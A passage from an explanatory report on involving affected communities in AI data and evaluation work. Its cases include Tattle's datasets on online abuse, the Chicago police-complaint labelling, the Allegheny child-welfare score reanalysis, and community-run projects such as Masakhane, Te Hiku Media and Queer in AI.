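Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, gave its contributors similar influence over categories. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) examines how Tattle builds datasets about online abuse. Chandhiramowuli followed Tattle from April to December 2024, sat in on its online sessions and helped with one of the projects. The study also draws on 12 interviews with staff and contributors. It describes the work from the inside and does not test whether the datasets made any model safer.

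One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Eight to ten people from feminist media organisations met online for an hour a week to add slurs and describe how severe each one was and whom it targeted. They pointed out that some sexual slurs against women also demean sex work as a job, and suggested "profession" as a new category.

The other dataset tests chatbots in Hindi. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, commissioned 2,000 prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle invited 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others to six 90-minute workshops. Contributors argued that the second topic should be sexual violence, which would include harms the law does not treat as crimes. Some people mainly talked about cases they knew while others turned the discussion into prompts, so people could contribute even if they were uncomfortable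 with shared online documents.

Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the industry rate in India, and later shared out the money left in the budget. Most contributors were satisfied, but one past contributor declined to join because the pay was too low. The equal rate also meant different things to a salaried lecturer and a freelancer.

Tattle also wanted contributors to help decide what happened to the datasets, such as whether social media companies should get the slur list free after neglecting abuse in Indian languages for years. Most contributors thought Tattle should make these decisions. Some faced physical violence in their work, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. Those who had a view mostly wanted platforms to use the data, and one said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Only one pressed for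 more independence and control.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot repair past harm, because the people harmed still have no power to hold the companies to account. Tattle's experience supports this, but some of its contributors cared more about the labels than about running the dataset. Collective control takes time, and these contributors already had demanding jobs.

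### Speed and size

Crowd work is far quicker and cheaper than workshops with community members. Lerner and colleagues spent about $4,000 to have 1,000 people judge 20 pairs of comments each, or 20 cents a judgment. Tattle would have paid its 23 contributors about $4,200 for 2,000 prompts, or $2.10 a prompt, if all of them had attended every workshop. The comparison is rough, because writing a prompt takes more thought than choosing one of four answers and because Tattle's figure leaves out staff time. Tattle learned that funders would probably consider a larger dataset made this way too expensive.

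Gao and colleagues estimate that a task a small team could define and outsource in a week may take months with workshops. Splitting the workshops by language improved the discussion but doubled the organising work, and when they published, they had not yet decided whether they could manage a Portuguese workshop.

A classifier trained on a small dataset can still be useful. The feminicide classifiers were trained on about 400 articles, and many groups found them useful. But the groups they didn't work well for needed more examples of particular kinds of death, and a few dozen volunteers cannot label enough articles to fill every such gap. Community members could instead write and revise the categories, and the project could pay a larger group to apply them. The community members would then check a sample of the labels, including some that nobody disputed. This would cost less than running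 workshops for the whole process, though the larger group would still need decent pay and a way to question the instructions.

### Distress

Labelling abusive or violent text means reading a lot of it. This is hard on anyone, but affected communities include people who have experienced the same kind of violence. Recruiting them for that experience can improve the labels, but it can also make the work more distressing for them.

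Tattle opened its documents to contributors only during workshops and held at most one workshop a week. For the Hindi prompts, it also paid for counselling from therapists trained in trauma. Working in groups meant nobody had to read the material alone. The feminicide workshops included a breathing exercise and time to mourn the victims. Some participants were furious at the headlines, and one group leader described them as "having fun but together being outraged".

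These precautions are sensible, and participants valued the company. Neither project reports measuring whether its contributors were less distressed than isolated crowdworkers, who often get no support. Limiting exposure also slows the labeling, because a group that meets for 90 minutes a week will label far less than someone working full time.

Gao and colleagues came to think that more participation is not always better, partly for this reason. They let people choose among discussing categories, finding articles, leading a group and labelling. Of the roughly 45 people who attended the second round of workshops, about 17 chose not to label articles by themselves afterwards.

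## What do communities see in the results that researchers miss?

In *The Data are Clear*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Megan Price writes that many scientists think it is right to involve affected communities but fear that doing so will make the science worse. Price directs HRDAG, a non-profit that uses statistics to document human rights violations. She and Nathan Matias, who founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, think participation can improve the science. Their paper *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) names five points at which the public can improve a study of an AI system: equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

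Equipoise, a term from medical trials, means here that people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared way of finding out and accept the outcome. Rules for allocating donated organs need something similar, because a rule that helps one patient makes another wait longer. An algorithm ranks Americans waiting for a kidney, about 115,000 in 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), public input and transparency were key to overhauling it. If patients and doctors agree beforehand on what would count as a better rule, those who lose out have less reason to call the evaluation rigged.

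The cost of care misled the developers of the health algorithm, and it can mislead evaluators too if they choose to measure it. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* points out that costs also fall when patients stop going to the doctor, and patients may notice that long before it appears in the statistics.

Matias and Price illustrate explanation, or working out why a system behaves as it does, with a field experiment on Reddit, a discussion site where an algorithm decides which posts to promote. Readers who fact-check a dubious article and find an error might vote it down, or the algorithm might count their comments as interest and promote it. According to a summary of *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, testing hypotheses with participants led to a theory of how people's fact-checking changes what the algorithm recommends.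 Talking to the community can also reveal that the platform changed something halfway through a study. Researchers might otherwise mistake the effects of that change for effects of their experiment.

Inference is drawing wider conclusions from data. It goes wrong when people are missing from the data. For example, a count of homeless people based on shelter records leaves out everyone who avoids shelters. Interpretation is deciding what a finding means. A police force that reports finding 99.9% of missing children may be doing an excellent job or closing cases too early, and families can help determine which.

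### One category per complaint

In November 2015, Charles Green asked the Chicago police for every closed complaint against an officer since 1967. A court had sentenced him at 16 to life in prison for a quadruple murder. He had served 24 years, and he hoped the files would help prove his innocence. The police never replied, so he sued.

A judge ordered the police to hand over the complaints from 2011 to 2015 by the end of 2018, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Properly Withheld 48 Years’ Worth of Police Misconduct Files* (2022). In January 2020 Judge Alison Conlon found that the city had wilfully disobeyed, fined it $4,000 and ordered the release of the older files too. Higher courts overturned her order on the older files, but those from 2011 to 2015 became public. (Price's account has a federal judge ordering the release in a suit by the Invisible Institute, a small non-profit newsroom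 in Chicago. The Institute itself credits Green's case, which was in the state courts.)

The Invisible Institute used the files for Beneath the Surface, a project on gender-based violence by police. The files contained about 27,000 complaints, spread over hundreds of thousands of pages of forms, memos, interviews and pictures. The police had given each complaint one primary category, chosen by whoever took it down. HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021) explains that if someone alleged sexual misconduct during a search, the police might record only "improper search of person", so a count of sexual misconduct in the official data would miss the complaint.

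Researchers could learn almost nothing from some of the police's categories. Trina Reynolds-Tyler, the Institute's data director, told Khwaja (2021) that one was called "conduct unbecoming - miscellaneous" and another "miscellaneous - conduct unbecoming" (*Vol. 3 Issue 11* of the Institute's newsletter).

Reynolds-Tyler is from the South Side of Chicago and had worked on an earlier project in which young people talked about the police. Young Black women often told her about stalkers, harassment and fights at school, and about what happened when the authorities got involved. She expected to find similar stories in the complaints.

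HRDAG trained community organisers, human rights experts and other residents to read the complaints and label what they found. Unlike the police, they could record everything a complaint contained. Their labels included "sexual violation", "neglect", "disabled" and "policing parents and children". According to Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches*, more than 200 volunteers met weekly for five months and labelled over 4,000 complaints, about 15% of the total.

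A model named Judy learned from these labels and sorted the remaining complaints by how likely they were to concern each topic. Investigators still had to read the complaints it picked out, but they could start with a pile that Reynolds-Tyler called "a haystack full of needles".

In October 2021, before publishing, the Institute discussed early findings at a series of events. Some were only for Black women and non-binary people, some only for Black men, and some for anyone. Reynolds-Tyler expected survivors to attend and wanted their advice on how to talk about the findings and put them in context.

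It is unclear how much of this required the community. A careful outsider who read the full text of a complaint would probably also have recognised an allegation of sexual assault. These allegations were hidden in the official data because the police assigned each complaint only one category, and the volunteers' extra labels would have helped no matter who assigned them. The residents contributed more clearly by knowing what else to look for.

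### From 54 complaints to missing persons

Volunteers noticed how often people complained that the police had done little about a missing relative. The model helped find 54 such complaints, and Reynolds-Tyler took them to Sarah Conway, a reporter at City Bureau, another Chicago non-profit newsroom. They spent two years on the subject, analysing more than a million police records and interviewing over 40 people.

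The police had told the city council that 99.9% of juveniles reported missing between 2000 and 2016 had come home or been located, and that they investigated every case equally. But Reynolds-Tyler and Conway recall in Pulitzer on the Road's *Transcript for Trina Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway* that families said officers told them to wait a day or more before reporting someone missing, although the law sets no waiting period. Officers also told Black mothers that their daughters had probably run off with a boy, and sometimes refused to take a report at all.

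These accounts led the reporters to check the police data against murder charges, autopsy reports and news stories. They found 11 homicides that the police had marked "non-criminal", which more than doubled the official number of homicides among missing-persons cases, according to City Bureau's *Reporters Sarah Conway and Trina Reynolds-Tyler honored by the Pulitzer Prize Board*. In four other cases, detectives had written that the missing person had returned home, but the family said otherwise. The police had also closed the cases of two Black teenage girls who were still missing and turned out to have been murdered.

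This is better evidence for participation than the hidden sexual assaults. An analyst working only from the police database could have counted the cases the police had closed. Families' accounts gave the reporters reason to doubt that a closed case meant the missing person had been found, and records from outside the police department supported those doubts. The 54 complaints were not enough to establish how common such neglect was, but the reporters could use them to decide where to look. Online Journalism Awards' *Missing in Chicago* reports that the investigation substantiated nearly all the types of allegation in the complaints.

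The series won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024 and prompted a review by the city's inspector general. Beneath the Surface also led to a later investigation with the news organisation ProPublica, which Khwaja describes in *Help Us Report on Sexual Assault and Misconduct*. Reporters spent a year reading more than 300 complaints of sexual assault and misconduct and identified 14 officers who may be repeat offenders. The police declined an interview but said they take all such allegations seriously.

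### A score for families

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is an algorithm that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool in August 2016. When somebody calls the county's hotline, the tool uses government records to estimate how likely each child is to be taken into foster care within two years, and turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

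The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, obtained data from the county and asked HRDAG to help analyse it. They published their results in 2023 in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*.

The developers relied on a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen true case (a child who was later removed from home) has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case (a child who was not), with ties counting as half:

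AUC = P(score of a true case > score of a non-case)

The version of the score that the ACLU analysed had an AUC of 0.739. An AUC of 0.5 means that a score ranks children no better than chance, and 1 means that it ranks every true case above every non-case.

Developers often compute AUC separately for each racial group and compare the results. This can hide a serious problem. Suppose everybody in two groups has one of these scores:

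| | True cases | Non-cases | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Group B | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking is perfect within each group, but children in group A who are not in danger score 5, while children in group B who are in danger score 3. Suppose the groups are the same size, half the children in each are in danger, and the county can investigate only half of all the children. It will investigate everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The county will then visit every family in group A that has done nothing wrong and help none of the children in danger in group B.

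Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure that detects this, the cross-group AUC (xAUC). It compares the scores of one group's true cases with those of the other group's non-cases. In the example, a true case from group A always scores higher than a non-case from group B, so that xAUC is 1. A true case from group B never scores higher than a non-case from group A, so the other xAUC is 0. This is the largest possible difference, even though the two ordinary AUCs are identical.

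AUC also stays the same if an agency lowers the score that triggers an investigation and sends caseworkers to twice as many homes, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue that comparing models by AUC hides "behind the veil of mathematical rigor" choices that policymakers should make.

### What the reanalysis found

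The xAUC results suggested that the tool performed significantly worse for Black people than for others under every grouping of the scores that the ACLU tried. The comparison of AUCs by race, which the developers had used to argue that the tool was fair, had not shown this disparity.

The ACLU also found that the developers mostly tested scores for individual children, while the staff who screen calls see only one score or label for the whole household. That label depends on the highest score in the home. In the ACLU's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. When somebody calls about the five-year-old, the family still gets the "high risk" label because of the fifteen-year-old's score, and the county investigates unless a supervisor objects.

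When the ACLU looked at children's individual scores, it found that Black and non-Black families received most score values at similar rates. But the household labels marked 33% of Black households as "high risk", compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not explain the difference, since Black households also scored higher than non-Black households with the same number of children.

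Some of the facts used to calculate the scores can never change. The tool used data on whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. In the data, 65% of Black households and 40% of other households had a member who had been in the jail. A parent's single jail stay from years ago would still count, even without a conviction.

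These permanent marks added very little accuracy. When the ACLU retrained the model without them, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing them also reduced racial disparity only slightly. Among reports involving at least five people, the gap between the shares of Black and non-Black households that the tool recommended investigating fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Still, when two models are almost equally accurate, somebody has to choose between them on other grounds, and a parent with an old jail record has an interest in that choice.

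Records of mental health treatment also affected scores. The ACLU found people whose data differed only in whether an alleged "perpetrator" had a behavioural health record, and those with the record scored up to three points higher. The data were likely to include only publicly provided treatment, so a parent who could afford a private therapist would usually avoid the extra points.

The ACLU asked the county twice for comment before publishing and got no reply. It analysed a version of the tool that the county had since replaced, although it believed several of the same design choices remained.

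### Where were the families?

Experts from two advocacy organisations carried out the Allegheny study. According to the ACLU's account of the method, they analysed anonymised records and official documents, and families had no role. HRDAG nevertheless presents the study as a lesson in "involving the public to correct bias". The study is a good argument for letting independent experts check public algorithms, but a county could do that without consulting any parents.

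Other researchers did talk to affected people, notably for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). According to the ACLU's summary of research on the tool, families worried about how the county used and oversaw it but had no clear way to get their concerns addressed. Affected residents and others who dealt with the tool also raised racial bias. Several of their remedies had nothing to do with the model and would not have emerged from comparing AUCs: better hiring and training of caseworkers, changes to state law, and a different relationship between the agency and the community.

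The county says it sought the community's views at various meetings, including six about this project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that the stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge.

Newer evidence complicates the case against the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared reports from before and after the county introduced it. Before, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in their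 findings, as the ACLU does in its own.

Both studies can be right, because the ACLU examined how the tool scored families, while Rittenhouse and colleagues examined what happened when staff used those scores rather than their judgment alone. A tool can label Black households "high risk" more often than other households and still be less unequal than staff deciding without it.

It is harder to decide what should count as a mistake. Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and white children, but they defined these by whether a child was later removed from home. The ACLU objects that removal is the agency's own decision, which the tool can influence. If the tool rates a child as high risk and caseworkers wrongly remove that child, the prediction counts as correct. Parents and children who have gone through a removal could help researchers find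 such cases, though they will not always agree with each other or with the caseworker about what should have happened.

### Asking how the data came about

Researchers in northeast Ohio have tried a smaller kind of participation, called FAIR2 Data Chats after the FAIR standards for sharing scientific data. Four to nine people who have been through a system, for example by applying for food assistance, share a meal with two or three researchers. They look at charts made from the system's records and talk about how officials collected the information. The researchers later return with a summary and ask the participants what is wrong with it.

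At one early session, participants did not believe the county's poverty rate was as low as the chart showed. When the researchers explained that the figure came from the census, three participants said they didn't think they had been counted, and one said, "We don't answer the door for the census."

Another discussion brought together seven young adults who had used homeless services but now had housing. They saw that about 30% of the homeless young people in local records appeared only in school data, not in the database of homeless services. Some could explain why. One had seen staff stand by during fights at a shelter, and another had slept in a car for three years. Schools did not always know that a student was homeless either, as one participant's parents had never told the school.

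These stories mattered for a statistical reason. To estimate how many people are homeless, including those on no list, researchers can compare two lists and see how much they overlap. With two lists, the simplest version is:

estimated total = (names on list 1 × names on list 2) / names on both

This assumes that everyone is equally likely to appear on a given list. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 200 young people are homeless. Half use services readily and have an 80% chance of being on each list. The other half avoid services and have a 20% chance. If the lists are otherwise independent, the expected numbers are:

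| | List 1 | List 2 | Both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use services | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Avoid services | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| Everyone together | 100 | 100 | 68 | 147 |

Estimating everyone as one group misses 53 people, most of them probably young people who stay away from services. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 200.

After the chat, the Ohio researchers made separate estimates by age group, race and gender identity. This helps only to the extent that these characteristics are related to who avoids services, and a good statistician might have done it anyway. The young people explained why the assumption fails, which the researchers couldn't have learned from a formula.

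Participants did not choose the research topic or carry out the analysis, so they had much less say than co-researchers would. But they could correct the researchers' account of their lives before anyone used it. One participant thanked the researchers for listening and said "no one ever did that".

### Generality, subjectivity, reliability and cost

Scientists reasonably worry that local knowledge does not generalise. What residents know about the Chicago police may not apply in Houston. This worry applies to the numbers, but less to the mistakes that residents help to find. Any police force that records only one category per complaint can lose the other allegations, and researchers elsewhere can check whether it does. Matias and Price also stress that AI systems adapt to the social setting where people use them, so a test that ignores the setting may not generalise well either.

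Some people with a stake in the results will be biased, but professional researchers make subjective choices too. The Allegheny developers described one threshold they used to choose variables as "rather arbitrary". Health researchers write in *Who should I involve in my research and why* that involving people with relevant experience helps researchers notice their own wrong assumptions. Having a stake is a good reason to check someone's claim against other evidence, as the missing-persons reporters did, but not to ignore it.

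Volunteers may also label inconsistently. The Chicago project dealt with this through training, and HRDAG's *Police Accountability in Chicago* describes weekly meetings where its staff trained analysts and volunteers and kept refining the process. Training makes consistency more likely, but a project can show it only by having several people label the same complaints separately and reporting how often they agree.

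The money and time needed depend on what researchers ask people to do. The seven young adults in Ohio each got $60 in gift cards for the first session and $50 for the follow-up, $770 in all, plus meals and staff time. Reading police complaints took hundreds of volunteers many evenings, but their labels let a model sort some 23,000 complaints that the volunteers had not read. The work can also be emotionally hard. Khwaja calls the later work on sexual assault files "incredibly taxing", though those readers were professional journalists.

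### Did participation make the difference?

Price writes that she and Matias hoped to show that participation strengthens AI science. The argument is sensible, but the data are less clear than she claims in her title. Matias and Price drew many of their examples from their own work, and people tend to remember the projects that went well. A volunteer effort that produced unusable labels, or a community meeting where nobody learned anything, is less likely to become a case study.

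None of these projects ran the same analysis with and without the community. The Reddit study was an experiment, but it tested fact-checking. The Ohio researchers published a table contrasting analyses done with and without the young people's input, but they wrote both columns themselves. The trial that Hughes and Duffy describe made a real comparison, but it tested an information leaflet, not the findings of a study. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience*, a paper on AI in health research, lists the effects of developing AI with the public as a question for future work.

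A fairly simple direct test would give two teams the same police complaints and budget, but include residents on only one. Each team would list the problems it thought the official data did not show. Reporters who did not know which team had made each claim would then check the claims against court records, autopsies and interviews, and count the false alarms as well as the discoveries.

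## What happens when a community runs the research and controls the data?

Most of the projects described so far began with researchers, who then invited a community in. Sometimes a community starts and runs the project itself and decides who may use the results, which Delgado and colleagues would call the "own" mode. Three organisations have worked this way for years: Masakhane, a network working on African languages; Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand; and Queer in AI, a volunteer group of queer researchers. They mostly deal with unfairness that approval rates don't capture, such as software that fails in their language or a research field that makes them unwelcome.

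### Masakhane

Translation software is trained on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages have very few such pairs. In May 2020, the Igbo edition of Wikipedia had 1,487 articles for 27 million speakers, and Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had no articles at all. Researchers were also scarce, and African institutions accounted for only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major language-technology conferences in 2018.

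*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how Masakhane tackled both shortages together. The network grew out of an African machine-learning school, the Deep Learning Indaba, and recruited through meetups, universities and Twitter. Anyone could join, with or without qualifications. Within a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

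A translation system needs people to write texts, translate them, select and check the data, train the model and judge its output. In a conventional project these people may never meet, and those who train the model often cannot read what it produces. Masakhane did not assign fixed roles. Someone who wanted school materials in their own language could follow a tutorial, train a small model on Google's online computing service, and then look for the kinds of text the model still needed. Members met weekly by video and voted on the agendas.

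They also found data that outsiders would have struggled to get. Nigerian members translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped the network obtain records that were officially public but hard to find in internal software.

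By late 2020 the network had published 46 benchmarks, each with a trained model and test scores for others to beat. They covered translation from English into 39 African languages, and a few other language pairs. The 33 members who contributed the benchmarks chose the languages.

Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of texts translated for missionary work, and the automatic tests used the same collection. To test the models on other subjects, eleven members corrected the models' translations of a COVID-19 survey and of TED talks, often with help from family or friends. They corrected 707 translations in nine languages in ten days.

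The scores below use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The maximum is 100.

| Language | Sentence pairs used in training | Missionary texts | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 35 | 12 | 34 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 39 | 86 | 49 |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 49 | not tested | 60 |

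Translations for six of the nine languages scored lower on the new subjects than on the missionary texts. The drop is more serious than it looks, because the new scores come from comparing each translation with a corrected copy of itself, which usually gives a higher score than comparing it with an independent translation.

Igbo and Yoruba had nearly the same amount of training data but very different scores on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed while the person correcting its output had to pick one. That is plausible, but a strict corrector would also produce a lower score than a lenient one, and two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only modestly.

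A conventional team could have hired translators to do this checking. For many of these languages, nobody had done it before.

### From volunteers to grants

In 2020 Masakhane relied on its members' free time and a grant from Google Cloud. Its offshoot, the Masakhane African Languages Hub in Kenya, now gives out grants. A pilot in 2025 drew 93 applications from 22 countries, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

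The Hub's later programme, LINGUA Africa, is much larger. Its partners include the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm, and a project can get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, iAfrica reports. The programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026).

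The 26 winning projects cover more than 50 languages and dialects. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists an Ethiopian university that will collect primary-school texts and speech in Awngi, and a Tanzanian college that will build a sign-language dataset. Five of the winners are based in the United States, France or the United Arab Emirates. The Hub announced the awards in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

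### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station. The Māori language had declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, and the station aimed to help revive it. According to the station's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in 2013 and passed two resolutions that led the station toward digital work.

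The station digitised thousands of hours of archived recordings, but transcribing them by hand was very slow. In 2018 it won public funding to teach computers Māori.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text. To get them, the station's team contacted every Māori group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that recorded the most phrases. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases on her own, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). She recalled the station promising, "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

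NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases. That came to about 310 hours of speech.

Engineers judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and it adopted a newer type of model. Telkom University's *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Techs Values* (2026) gives its accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

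### A better score and a broken dialect

Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told the NZ Herald (2024) that global technology companies build their tools without proficient Māori speakers. Leoni and colleagues describe a case where such speakers made a difference.

Before Te Hiku releases a new version of its recogniser, three or four engineers and two or three language and data specialists review the results together. One new version had a lower error rate, but the specialists noticed that it no longer handled a feature of their region's speech. Many people in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, although the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

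The recogniser also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists were willing to release it with that fault, since either word could be grammatical, but they refused to release one that garbled the speech of the tribes it was for.

The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English recordings they had recently added, in which the sound "h" matches the letter "h". They added about 90 hours from the public recording campaign, which included plenty of regional speech, and more than 500 hours of artificial data that switched between languages. The model then handled the dialect again, and its error rate fell further. Because the team added both sets at once, it is unclear which one fixed the problem, or whether the English recordings had caused it.

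A company could have caught the mistake by testing each dialect separately, but somebody would have had to know which dialects to test and then persuade the company to delay a model with a better score. At Te Hiku, the people who knew the dialect could hold the model back themselves.

### Guardianship and the CARE principles

Te Hiku's promise to its speakers is an example of data sovereignty, a people's or community's authority over how others collect, hold and use data from or about them. Outsiders have often taken Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or credit. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) therefore includes a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The charter of Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, also calls for Māori to help govern the archives that hold their data.

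Sovereignty also matters when official records are incomplete. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) cites an Urban Indian Health Institute count of 5,712 missing or murdered Indigenous people in the United States. Only 116 of them appeared in federal databases. A community that can collect its own data does not have to rely on databases that omit most of its cases.

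Te Hiku bases its approach on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it looks after recordings without owning them. Its Kaitiakitanga licence allows the recordings to be used only for the benefit of Māori people, whereas an ordinary open licence lets anybody use data for almost any purpose, including making a product to sell. A version of the licence covers recordings that customers submit to Te Hiku's transcription tool. Customers remain the guardians of these recordings and can choose whether to let them be used to improve the service. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* points out that people who upload material to Google's services, by contrast, give Google the right to make new works from it, which may include training AI.

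The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published general rules of this kind in 2019. They are known as the CARE principles:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them. For Māori speakers, that could mean a tool that transcribes their grandparents' interviews.
- Authority to control: they should decide who may use the data and for what.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how their work supports the community, and help its members gain the skills to use the data themselves.
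- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including any later use that nobody planned at the start.

The CARE principles were written in response to the open data movement, and in particular to the FAIR standards, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data) and reusable. FAIR concerns how easily people can use data, while CARE concerns who benefits and who decides. A dataset can satisfy both. For example, a public catalogue could describe the Māori recordings and explain whom to ask for access. But if anyone can download the recordings without asking, the community no longer has authority to control their use.

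Masakhane's Hub required recipients of its January 2026 grants to make all data, models and code freely available, according to Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open*. Birhane and colleagues had warned in 2022 that companies could use Masakhane's open data to improve their products without doing much for the speakers. Google and Microsoft now support the Hub's work on open datasets, which they will be able to use. This arrangement may still be worthwhile, since African universities and start-ups get the money and can use one another's data, but speakers give up the power to refuse uses they dislike.

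### Queer in AI

Queer in AI began with an informal meetup at a large AI conference in 2017. By 2023 it had about 870 members in more than 47 countries, according to *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), a study by the group's organisers. It initially had a president and officers, but abolished these posts because no small group could represent such a varied community and because prominent queer activists often face harassment. Members now do most of the organising on Slack, where 45 of the 49 active channels are public.

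The group's biggest programme pays graduate school application costs. Fees and compulsory tests can easily exceed $1,000, and some queer students have lost their families' financial support. Between 2020 and early 2023 the group gave about $128,000 to 160 people, without trying to judge who deserved it. Of the 46 who answered a feedback survey, 40% said the money had saved them from skipping groceries or bills.

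By the end of 2022, the group had also run 13 workshops and 35 social events. On average, members rated how welcome they felt at 3.38 out of 5 for AI conferences and 4.16 for Queer in AI's own workshops.

When conferences moved online during the pandemic, some registration systems required legal names, which can reveal that someone is trans. Some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian". Queer in AI wrote a guide for organisers and helped several leading conferences revise their registration forms, sometimes only after threatening to withdraw its own events. Ovalle and colleagues admit that relatively few conferences have adopted the guide.

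The group has probably had more effect on publishing. Databases and other people's papers often still cite trans researchers by a former name. Queer in AI and another campaign group pressed publishers to let authors correct their names, and most AI venues now have a policy for this. Queer in AI also built a program that checks a new paper's references for outdated names. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for language-technology researchers, added the program to its system for preparing final versions of papers.

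These changes make it easier for queer people to work in AI. In *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, writing for the group, argue that a field that excludes people cannot build systems those people can trust, and that affected communities should be able to stop harmful systems. It is reasonable to hope that including people will make algorithms fairer, but it would be hard to show that a travel grant or a corrected citation had that effect.

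### Burnout, hierarchy and uneven reach

Ovalle and colleagues report that 70% of the group's organisers said they did not have enough time for the work, and some described exhaustion and anxiety. Only a quarter had received any recognition for their work from a boss or academic adviser. The group's loose structure also made it difficult for newcomers and neurodivergent members to keep track of what was going on.

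The group still has a hierarchy, even though it abolished the role of president. Experienced "core organisers" have considerable power over its direction. Two paid administrators, who cost $33,220 in 2022, also have more influence than ordinary members, though they serve for only a year. Control over money is even more centralised. For security reasons, the group's parent charity lets only one organiser send payments through PayPal, and the charity's chief executive has to send all bank transfers.

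The group's reach is global but uneven. Members need to know English, meetings tend to suit European and American time zones, and events usually take place alongside conferences that attract researchers from richer countries. PayPal works badly in China, India and much of Africa, so sending grants there can be difficult. Lesbians are underrepresented among both organisers and members.

### Who decides, who pays and who holds the data

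| | Masakhane | Te Hiku Media | Queer in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members chose the languages and voted on agendas. The Hub and its partners now select projects for grants. | Staff decide, under the guidance of the five iwi. Language specialists can delay a release. | Anyone can propose or run an activity, but core organisers have more influence. |
| Who pays | At first, volunteers gave their time and Google gave computing. Foundations and technology companies now support the Hub. | Several New Zealand government funds | Mostly companies, plus donations |
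| What happens to the data | Open to everyone | Te Hiku guards it for the benefit of Māori. | A few organisers can see survey answers, and the group publishes totals. |

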